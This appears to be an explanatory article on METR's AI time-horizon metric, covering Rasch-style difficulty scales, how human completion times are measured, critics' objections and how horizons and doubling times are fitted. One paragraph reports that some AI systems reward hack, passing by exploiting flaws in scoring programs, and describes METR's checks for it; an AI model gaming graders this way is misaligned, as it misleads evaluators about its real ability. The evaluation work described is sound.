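# Anchoring AI task difficulty to human completion time and other task properties

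## Two ways to put AI tasks on one difficulty scale

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. An AI system's score is the percentage of tasks it gets right. The system may be a language model alone, or an agent that combines a model with software so that it can run programs and take many actions in a row. AI systems released years apart have usually attempted different benchmarks, so comparing the systems requires putting all the tasks on one scale of difficulty.

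One way to put AI tasks on a single difficulty scale is to use an anchor, a property of tasks that people measure without using AI results and that sets the scale's units. The best-known anchor is human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has used human time since 2025 to place AI systems going back to 2019 on a single graph. The main alternative links benchmarks through AI systems that were tested on more than one of them.

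### Why percentage scores expire

Percentage scores distinguish AI systems only while the test is neither too hard nor too easy for them. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein describes the usual course of a benchmark. AI systems do badly at first, developers improve them, and scores eventually flatten out near 100%, or somewhat lower if some tasks contain errors. Once the benchmark has saturated, somebody writes a harder one, and scores start again from a low number that has no known relation to the old high one.

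A set of tasks can be useful for comparing AI systems only within a narrow range of ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, reports results on 66 one-step tasks that take a person 30 seconds at most, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password. GPT-2 got 40% of them, GPT-3 65%, GPT-3.5 95%, the first GPT-4 98% and OpenAI's later o1 100%, so these tasks barely distinguish the last three systems. On 97 longer tasks, which take people from one minute to 30 hours, GPT-3 got 0%, GPT-3.5 1%, GPT-4 23% and o1 54%. These tasks clearly separate GPT-4 from o1 but barely distinguish GPT-3 from GPT-3.5.

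A percentage score also depends on which tasks are in the test. Removing the ten easiest would lower every score, even though the AI systems hadn't changed. Some benchmark developers deliberately keep the questions that the best AI systems of the day get wrong, which partly explains the low scores at launch.

### Ability, difficulty and the Rasch model

Psychometrics, the statistics of human testing, can separate a test-taker's ability from a test's difficulty. It starts from the success probability p, the chance that a given AI system succeeds at a given task on one attempt. Probabilities are awkward to add and subtract because they bunch up near 0 and 1, so statisticians convert them to logits. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1−p). A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of 1, 88% has 2, 95% has 3, and 99% has about 4.6. Probabilities below 50%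 have the matching negative values, so 27% has a logit of −1.

The Rasch model gives each AI system one number, its ability, and each task one number, its difficulty, and connects them like this:

logit(p) = ability − difficulty

An AI system with ability 2 therefore has a 73% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 1, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 27% chance at difficulty 3. A task's difficulty is the ability level at which a system is equally likely to succeed or fail.

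Item response models are statistical models that estimate abilities and difficulties, which can't be observed directly, by finding the numbers that best reproduce a table of successes and failures. The simplest is the Rasch model. It gives each AI system a single ability number, so it can't represent one system being better than another at writing code but worse at reading images.

### The zero and the unit are arbitrary

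The scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so every predicted probability stays the same, and no amount of test data can distinguish the old numbers from the new ones.

The Rasch scale has no natural unit either. The formula above is logit(p) = slope × (ability − difficulty) with the slope set to 1. Tripling every ability and difficulty changes the predictions if the slope stays at 1, but not if the slope is cut to a third. Setting the slope to 1 is a convention that makes one logit the unit.

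Anyone who fits such a model has to choose the scale's zero point and unit arbitrarily. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a close relative of the Rasch model, with a separate slope for each benchmark. They fixed the scale by assigning difficulty 0 and slope 1 to WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning. GPT-5 has a capability of about 2.6 on this scale, a number they concede is not very informative by itself. Celsius similarly based his temperature scale on the freezing and boiling points of water, but most people are familiar with those reference points.

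Equal steps on such a scale also may not represent equal differences in what it measures. *General capability* compares this to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The equal spacing comes from the formula the statistician chose.

Shifting or stretching the scale does no harm within one test, because all the numbers change together. But when researchers analyse two tests separately, each has its own zero and unit, so the numbers from the two tests are not directly comparable.

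### Linking through shared AI systems, or through an anchor

Overlap linking aligns the scales of two tests using AI systems that took both. Suppose one system has ability 3 on the first scale and −1 on the second, and another has 4 and 1. The second scale then has two units for every one on the first, so halving its numbers and adding 3.5 converts them to the first scale. One shared system would be enough if the scales differed only in their zero point, but a second is needed to match the units. Tests can also be linked in a chain, with some AI systems connecting the first to the second and others connecting the second to the third.

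In practice, researchers fit everything at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. They left out systems with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Their method also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated ranking of AI systems. The method requires no knowledge of what the tasks are like, and it is very cheap because it reuses existing scores.

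The method's weak point is its reliance on AI systems that took both tests. A shared system is informative only if it gets a middling score on both. A score near zero shows that a test is hard but gives little indication of how hard, and Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Tests made many years apart may have no usable systems in common. GPT-2 can hold so little text at once that it could not run in METR's agent software, and Kwa and colleagues entered zeros for it on the longer tasks.

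Anchoring difficulty to human completion time removes the need for shared AI systems. Kwa and colleagues set each task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of its human time, so they only have to estimate the parameters for each AI system. For each system, they fit a curve of the probability of success against human time. The system's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. Each horizon is estimated from that system's results alone, whereas adding a new system to an ordinary item response model can change the estimated task difficulties and therefore the other systems' estimated abilities.

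### Two suites with nothing in common

An invented example shows what the anchor adds. An AI system called Old attempted suite A some years ago, and another called New has just attempted suite B. Neither has attempted the other's tasks.

| Task | AI system | Success rate | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Old | 73% | 15 seconds |
| A2 | Old | 27% | 1 minute |
| B1 | New | 73% | 1 hour |
| B2 | New | 27% | 4 hours |

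Under the Rasch model, A1 lies one logit below Old's ability and A2 lies one logit above it. B1 and B2 have the same positions relative to New. Without the last column, nothing connects the two pairs. New could have the same ability as Old, or be 50 logits better or worse, and the success rates would be the same. More attempts by Old on suite A and New on suite B would make those rates more precise but would not show how the two models compare.

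Human times can put both suites on one scale. In each suite, a task that takes a person four times as long is two logits harder, so difficulty rises by one logit each time the human time doubles. Old has an even chance of success at 30 seconds, which is halfway between its two tasks in doublings, and New has an even chance at two hours. Two hours is 240 times 30 seconds, or 7.9 doublings, so New is 7.9 logits above Old. By the same calculation, New should succeed at A2 about 99.9% of the time and Old at B1 about 0.1% of the time, though nobody has tried either pairing.

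The whole method assumes that human completion time relates to difficulty in the same way in both suites, which the table cannot confirm. An hour-long task in B must be as hard for AI systems as an hour-long task like those in A would be.

It can fail undetected. Suppose the tasks in suite B involve reading images, and this makes them three logits harder for AI systems than tasks like those in suite A that take humans the same time. New would then be 10.9 logits better than Old. The success rates in the table would be the same, because the tasks' extra difficulty and New's extra ability cancel out.

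The link between human time and difficulty can also change slope between the suites, where the example has no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 real tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If it did not rise at all over that range in the invented example, 3.9 of the 7.9 doublings would add no difficulty and New would be only 4 logits ahead, though the two time horizons would still be 30 seconds and two hours.

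Running the same AI systems on two real suites directly tests whether the suites share the same link, and the results are mixed. Kwa and colleagues repeated their procedure on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from open-source software projects. If the link were the same, each AI system should get roughly the same time horizon on both suites. Claude 3 Opus got 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 got 39 and 51 minutes, so no constant factor could correct the mismatch. Kwa and colleagues attribute it largely to the human times. Those for SWE-bench Verified were estimates for an engineer who already had a few hours' familiarity with the code, and they were much too low for the easiest tasks. On that reading, sharing the same link depends partly on both suites using times for the same sort of person working under the same conditions.

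The link between human completion time and AI difficulty varies much more across different kinds of work. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Smaller differences can arise even when one organisation expands its own task suite. When announcing Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) said that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that this had probably changed the measured trend slightly.

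### Why METR chose human time

Task difficulty could be anchored to many things besides human time. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggested a difficulty rating from 1 to 10, the years of education a task demands, and the share of people who succeed at it. Rein said that METR had looked at some alternatives but had certainly not tried them all. The case for human time rests on practical advantages, which do not show that it is the best anchor.

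The most obvious advantage of measuring difficulty in human time is that everyone knows what an hour of work is. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calls human time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. Human time also covers a wide range. METR's original tasks ran from one second to 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000, whereas a rating out of ten can't go above ten and the share of people who succeed can't fall below zero.

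Human completion time also connects task difficulty to work that people do. METR times people with relevant expertise who might plausibly do such tasks in their jobs, because other people's times would be little help in judging what an AI system could take over. According to Kwa and colleagues, the shortest tasks that could stand alone as economically relevant projects take about an hour. AI systems also seemed to be weak at long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR observed that agents have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than carrying out single steps.

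Filan raised an objection about what the scale measures. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for people who know how, yet most people would call it the harder task. Timing only those who can do a task hides how few of them there are. Rein answered that METR wants to factor expertise out. Existing benchmarks already require increasingly rare knowledge, and AI systems that solve olympiad mathematics could still struggle with something like booking a flight. He suggested that human time among competent people comes closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he called this an open area. His answer is reasonable for someone interested in long, self-directed work, but it means that a task can be short on this scale and still be very hard for an AI system that lacks the knowledge.

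The scale covers a wide but limited range of difficulty. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the best AI systems had nearly exhausted METR's enlarged task suite. Cotra gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026 METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Unlike a percentage score, human completion time lets new tasks join the old scale as soon as people's times are known, without running older models such as GPT-2 on them. This assumes that the link between human time and AI difficulty also holds for tasks of that length.

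### Whose hours they are

A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though many people think it means that an AI system can work by itself for that long. METR explains in the questions and answers accompanying *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the figure measures the difficulty of tasks, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents look fewer things up, and often write in one go a program that a person would build by trial and error. Running all night on a problem does not raise an AI system's time horizon if it fails to solve it.

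A set of independent short tasks does not add up to a long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish within the hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

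## How human completion times are measured

METR gets most of its human completion times by paying people, whom it calls baseliners, to do the tasks and timing them. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, for the first version of the time horizon. METR reduces the baseliners' attempts at each task to a single number.

### Three sources of tasks

The first task suite drew its 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. They cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Each has written instructions, usually some code or data to start from, and a program that scores the result. One of the shortest is to find a simple fact from Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular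 simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor.

RE-Bench adds seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. One is to make a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. The remaining 66 tasks are the one-step questions that take up to 30 seconds, and they make up SWAA (software atomic actions). METR's staff first wrote 71 such questions without trying any AI system on them, then removed the five that more than one baseliner had failed.

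The three collections leave a gap between short and long tasks. Most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so very few tasks support a time horizon of about a minute. Time Horizon 1.1 did not fill this gap, since all the tasks it added came from HCAST. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. It also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks, so a task's position on the difficulty scale can change after it is added.

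### The baseliners and the clock

The HCAST baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks, according to passages from the HCAST paper that Nathan Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. The baseliners work in the same computer environment as the AI agents, generally with the same instructions and tools, and are asked to finish as quickly as possible. METR records their screens and audio so reviewers can catch cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools.

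Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour and could earn two bonuses. Anyone who succeeded at a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person to succeed also received their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. On a task with an average of four hours, someone on $80 an hour would get $160 extra for succeeding and another $320 for being the fastest.

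RE-Bench needed a different procedure because its tasks have no definite end point. For example, a script can always be made to run a little faster. METR therefore gave baseliners eight hours to get the best score they could, and allowed them to use AI tools. Every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours long, and an AI system succeeds if it reaches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

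METR's employees did the SWAA tasks. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much for a two-second task, so METR built a web application that starts the clock after the general instructions and stops it when the person answers. METR collected four attempts at each multiple-choice question and three at each fill-in question.

### From several attempts to one number

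The scoring program gives each attempt a score from 0 to 1, and many tasks allow only those two values. For the others, METR sets a target score that baseliners try to reach and that an AI system must reach to succeed. An HCAST time is therefore the time a person needs to meet the same standard that is applied to AI systems.

METR then takes the geometric mean of the n successful completion times, which is the nth root of their product. People's times on the same task are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so a single very slow person can greatly raise an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts the success of AI systems better. METR estimates, in a note on the limits of its method, that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

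METR records a task's human completion time as the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Suppose three people complete a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up after six. METR leaves out the failed attempt and takes the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which gives two hours. The ordinary average of the three successful times would be two hours and 20 minutes.

The failed attempt still provides some information, because the fourth person would have needed more than six hours, if they could have done the task at all. Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive, can use "more than six hours" directly. Fitting a log-normal curve to all four attempts with this method gives a typical time of about three hours. If the fourth person had quit after ten minutes, the estimate would have stayed at two hours, because nearly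 everyone needs more than ten minutes for such a task.

### Times that nobody measured

Some tasks have no successful human attempts whose times can be averaged. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 of the 169 tasks in the first suite. They based these estimates on expert judgement, measured times for similar tasks, and how long people took on a task when checking that it worked, without the strict conditions of a timed attempt.

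Estimated times are most common for long tasks, the range that the best AI systems have now reached. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only 5 of them. The first suite had 14 such tasks, 6 of them with measured times. Cotra gives the estimated times of long tasks as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon literally. METR has since marked time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on this suite.

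There is little evidence on how accurate such estimates are. Kwa and colleagues made one small check, on only six tasks, when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose annotators had sorted the tasks into broad time bands. Four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" band took METR's baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes that Kwa and colleagues had assigned to the band. The annotators assumed some familiarity with the code, which must account for part of the difference. Two tasks from the band of one to four hours each took between two and three hours, much as the annotators expected.

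Such an error can change the slope of the measured trend as well as its level. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note on the limits of the method, relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if METR consistently overestimates or underestimates how long people take on long tasks, it may be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Failed attempts

Failures are common on all but the shortest tasks. Baseliners succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks but in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. On the longer tasks, their success rate was often below 50%.

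Kwa and colleagues left out the failures for two reasons. Estimating how the chance of success rises with time spent would take many more attempts per task than they could collect. They also thought that people often fail for reasons that don't apply to AI systems, such as boredom, interruptions or expertise in the wrong field. The pay scheme encouraged some of these failures, since a baseliner who was stuck could earn more by making a quick guess and moving to another task.

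Kwa and colleagues accept that leaving out failures makes the human times too short, especially on long tasks, which makes AI systems look weaker than they are. As an experiment, they also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners. It was about an hour and a half, though one might expect about eight hours, since METR paid the baseliners for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues regard this result as artificially low and blame the incentives. If incentives are only part of the explanation and some baseliners found the tasks too hard, the long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest.

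*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted under a pseudonym on the discussion forum LessWrong on 29 November, found that taking failed attempts into account raises time horizons by 28 to 47%. That range depends on how failures are interpreted. Standard survival analysis assumes that when people stop is unrelated to how much longer they would have needed. METR's baseliners had a financial reason to drop the tasks that looked longest, which would make the correction too small. Failures by people from the wrong speciality would make it too large, because human time is supposed to describe someone with the relevant skills.

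### Few attempts per task

A typical timed HCAST task has only about three successful human attempts. METR's confidence intervals don't include the resulting uncertainty, because METR calculates them by resampling tasks and AI attempts while keeping every human time fixed. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also had to treat human times as known because it lacked the raw data, and its author warns that this makes its intervals too narrow.

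ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times when calculating time horizons and found that the confidence intervals widened by only 14%. In Time Horizon 1.1, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was already 170 to 729 minutes, mostly because tasks with the same human time vary so much in difficulty for AI systems. Chance errors in the human times also largely cancel out over a suite of this size, since some times will be too long and others too short.

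Errors that all the tasks share don't cancel out. If METR's baseliners were all slower than the people they are meant to represent, every human time and every time horizon would be too long by about the same factor. ErnestScribbler calculated that a shared error as large as the usual variation between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon of 320 minutes could then be anywhere from about 2 hours 20 minutes to more than 12 hours.

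The doubling time is much less sensitive. It changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow.

### Stronger people on harder tasks

ErnestScribbler points out that the people who did the harder tasks may have been more skilled than those who did the easier ones. This bias could change the doubling time, and the available data are not enough to rule it out. ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data needed to check.

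There are good reasons to expect some bias of this kind. METR tries to give baseliners tasks that suit them, and even if it assigned tasks at random, leaving out the failures would have a similar effect. Suppose one person always takes twice as long as another. Both finish an easy task, in one hour and two hours, and METR records the geometric mean, 1.4 hours. On a hard task, the faster person finishes in ten hours and the slower one gives up, so METR records ten hours. If both had finished, it would have recorded 14. The hard task is ten times as long as the easy one, but METR's scale makes it only about seven times as long, so AI systems that learn to do it get too little credit.

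Kwa and colleagues tested how much the choice of people affects their results. They repeated the analysis using only baseliners whose abilities they felt sure of. They also ran it on the tasks with at least two timed attempts, using the best time on each task and then the worst. The results were largely the same, which is reassuring for tasks that several people completed, but less so for hard tasks that only one person or nobody finished.

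### Newcomers and maintainers

Baseliners almost always start a task without prior context, whereas most professionals work on projects they know. Kwa and colleagues compared the two on real work from one of METR's own code repositories. They took five recent issues (reported bugs or requested changes), split one in two, and recorded how long the repository's maintainers needed for each. They also gave some of the issues to outside contractors, and maintainers scored the contractors' solutions. A score of 1 meant the work was acceptable as it stood, 0.75 that it was acceptable but had blemishes, and 0.25 that it needed changes before maintainers could accept it.

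| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a missing-file error) | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| 8 (a change to a statistical procedure) | 20 min | 113 min | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 9-2 (tried in a slightly different version) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| 11 (comments in ten files) | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long, and on issue 8 the long attempt did not produce acceptable work. Some had to look up an unfamiliar tool or statistical method used in the code.

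Kwa and colleagues also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the issues, and the contractors' times predicted the results better than the maintainers' times did. The clearest example is issue 11, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. It should have been easy for o1, which has a time horizon of 39 minutes, but none of the three AI systems fully solved it in about 30 attempts. Those failures are unsurprising given the contractor time of 93 minutes. The fit is still loose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved issue 9-2 in all five of its attempts, although the contractor's time of 69 minutes is more than twice the model's time horizon. The AI systems also struggled for a different reason from the contractors, since they knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

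Only one contractor worked on each of the four issues, so the exact ratios mean little, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need only a fraction of that time.

METR designed most of its tasks to need little background, so the gap should be smaller on them than in the repository, but it remains. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to set up a network connection. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took a quarter to three quarters of the time.

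### Witkin's objections and Kwa's reply

Witkin thinks problems like these make the METR graph worthless. He objects that the human times come from a handful of people per task, recruited from one social network, who lacked the expertise of those who would normally do the work. METR also paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. He concludes that the times are too long, possibly by a lot, which makes AI systems look far more capable than they are.

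Pay gave baseliners less reason to work slowly than Witkin suggests. Witkin points out that only the fastest person earned the speed bonus, so a baseliner with no hope of winning it could earn another $80 by spending an extra hour on the task. But that person could earn the same $80 by spending the hour on the next task, with a new chance of a bonus. Kwa and colleagues describe baseliners as keen to move on, which suggests that there usually was a next task. They complain that the incentives led people to give up too soon, which is nearly the opposite of Witkin's complaint.

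Witkin's argument about expertise, which relies on the comparison with the maintainers, is stronger. A task that takes a baseliner five hours may, as he rightly says, take a specialist one hour. Whether this makes the measured times wrong depends on what they are used for. Someone who wants to know if an AI system can replace an experienced employee needs the employee's time, and METR's horizons are much too long for that purpose. A newcomer's time works just as well for comparing AI systems, provided that METR uses the same sort of person throughout.

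Many of Witkin's critics told him that the trend would still hold if all the times were too long by the same factor. He replies that the factor probably differs between short and long tasks. He argues that very short tasks can't be done much faster, while specialists might do the long ones in far less time than METR's baseliners. The real range of task lengths would then be narrower than METR's, and progress would be slower.

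The little evidence available points the other way. In the repository comparison, maintainers were faster by a factor of at least 14 on the three five-minute issues and 5.5 on the 20-minute one. Reading instructions also takes up a larger share of baseliners' time on short tasks, and excluding failed attempts makes long tasks look too short. None of this is strong evidence about tasks of ten hours or more, for which most of the times are estimates.

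In a January 2026 note, Kwa answers METR's critics in general, without naming Witkin. He concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners, that each task has few timed attempts, and that different conventions for human times could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3, so the change could be considerably larger. But Kwa thinks that consistency matters more than the choice of convention, and that the paper's most important number was the speed of the long-run trend. The tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so in his view even an error that grew with length would not change the doubling time much. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports him on the errors it could test.

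Witkin also objects to the tasks themselves. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, so AI systems may have seen them in training. METR groups similar tasks into families, and Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST families in the first suite. Of these, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. An AI system that has memorised a solution will find the task much easier than its human time implies, and more careful timing of humans would not fix this. Kwa does not address this objection in his note.

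Kwa does address the complaint that the tasks are unrealistic. Witkin notes that no AI system in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, those with more of the complications of real work, such as unclear goals or limited resources. Kwa agrees that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. He explains that this is partly because companies can train AI systems on anything a program can grade. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate what AI systems can do, METR would have to make them more realistic than the companies' own. However, the paper's data support METR on the speed of progress. Success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves.

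METR's defenders also point out that other benchmarks show similar trends. In a comment at Transformer, which published his article, Witkin replied that these benchmarks share METR's faults and that many of their human times are annotators' guesses. The SWE-bench Verified check supports at least his claim about the human times.

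## From completion times to a time horizon

Once every task has a human time, METR runs an AI system on the whole suite. Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times on each task, and METR later settled on six. The data for one system form a table of roughly a thousand rows, one per run, each listing the task, its human time and whether the system succeeded or failed. METR fits a curve to this table, reads the time horizon off the curve and plots it against the system's release date.

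The results need checking first. Some AI systems get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the results. METR also checks that the system was allowed to generate enough text to finish.

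Recording only success or failure discards partial credit. When Kwa and colleagues used the raw scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was nearly two hours, about twice the usual figure. They think this overstates what recent systems can do, because averaging a score of 50% on a task is easier than matching a person half the time.

### The curve and its two numbers

METR assumes that an AI system's chance of success falls with human time t along this curve:

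p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The fit chooses two numbers for each AI system. The time horizon is h, because a task with t = h gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The slope b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. In logits, the same curve is

logit(p) = b × (log h − log t)

This is the Rasch formula with log h as the ability, log t as the difficulty and a slope added. Item response models with slopes usually have one slope per task, but METR used one per AI system. Because METR had far more tasks than systems, this left fewer slopes to estimate.

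Solving the first formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

If an AI system has h = 120 minutes and b = 0.8, an eight-hour task is four times as long as its 50% horizon, and the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 4^0.8), or about 25%. The system's 80% horizon is 120 × 0.25^(1/0.8), or about 21 minutes, because 1/p − 1 is 0.25 when p is 0.8. Its 99% horizon is only about 23 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

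With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. Since slopes differ, two AI systems can rank differently at different success rates. A system with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of 28 minutes, longer than the 21 minutes of the system in the example.

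METR fits h and b by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. Each run contributes the natural logarithm of the probability the curve assigned to its result. A failure where the curve predicted 50% success contributes −0.7, and a failure where it predicted 99.9% success contributes −6.9. One failure on such an easy task therefore counts as much as ten failures at 50%, and this matters a great deal for the strongest AI systems.

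### What 50% means for a single task

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that the AI system has an even chance of solving each two-hour task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the other half. The curve would be the same in both cases.

METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon, then measured at 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

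This affects how much it helps to run the system again after a failure. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would solve about 97% of the tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, repeated attempts would help mainly on the third of tasks with mixed results, so the share of tasks solved at least once would level off at around two thirds.

Averaging over easy and hard tasks that take humans the same time also flattens the curve, so a shallow slope doesn't necessarily mean that a system is erratic. In the worked example, the 80% horizon of 21 minutes could come from a system that fails the same fifth of 21-minute tasks every time.

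### Weights and confidence intervals

Many tasks are closely related. One family consists of making crosswords of different sizes, and an AI system that can make one can probably make the others. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks has a total weight of 4, instead of the 16 it would have with equal weights. SWAA's 66 short tasks belong to five families, so together they have no more weight than about 18 unrelated tasks.

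METR calculates confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It samples task families at random with replacement, so the same family can be drawn more than once. It then samples tasks within each drawn family, and runs within each drawn task, in the same way. Then it recalculates the weights and fits the curve to the resampled data. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and used the range covering the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

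The interval mostly reflects the choice of tasks. METR describes it as showing how likely the same estimate would be with an entirely new set of tasks. Rerunning the same tasks changes the estimate much less. When METR reran its original suite using different software for running agents, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 289 to 270 minutes and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164. The original interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about 110 minutes to 21 hours.

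Overlapping intervals can therefore make the ranking of two AI systems look more doubtful than it is. In Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's interval is 117 to 480 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's is 170 to 729. But both systems attempted the same tasks, so if METR had happened to choose harder ones, both horizons would have been shorter. The separate intervals don't show how much uncertainty the systems share. Judging the difference would require resampling the tasks repeatedly, using the same sample for both systems, and comparing their horizons each time.

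### From horizons to a doubling time

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. This means the horizon grows by a constant factor over equal periods, and its doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the line's slope. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for the best AI systems from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold in a year. The estimated doubling time for 80% horizons was 204 days.

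METR calculates each horizon without using release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the exponential shape does not come from that calculation. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, but both fitted poorly. Because they had only 12 leading systems, they decided against more flexible curves, which could easily have fitted noise in the data.

An error that changes every horizon by the same factor affects forecasts much less than an error in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues give the example of extrapolating from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to one working month, or 167 hours, which takes about eight doublings. If every horizon were really half as long, the forecast date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

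### When an AI system solves nearly everything

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% point to locate it well, and it had too few longer ones for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's horizon was about 12 hours, and no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. Cotra reports that 19 tasks were estimated to take people more than eight hours, and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

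The 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is correspondingly lopsided. The lower end is a bit less than half the estimate, and the upper end is more than five times the estimate. The upper end is also over twice as long as the longest task, so it comes entirely from extending the curve beyond the data. Some bootstrap samples include few of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed, and the curves fitted to those samples stay above 50% until far past the longest task.

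If an AI system succeeded in every run, there would be no best estimate. Raising h would always make the results slightly more probable, so the fitted horizon would grow towards infinity. Every bootstrap sample would also contain only successes, so the interval would have no finite lower end either.

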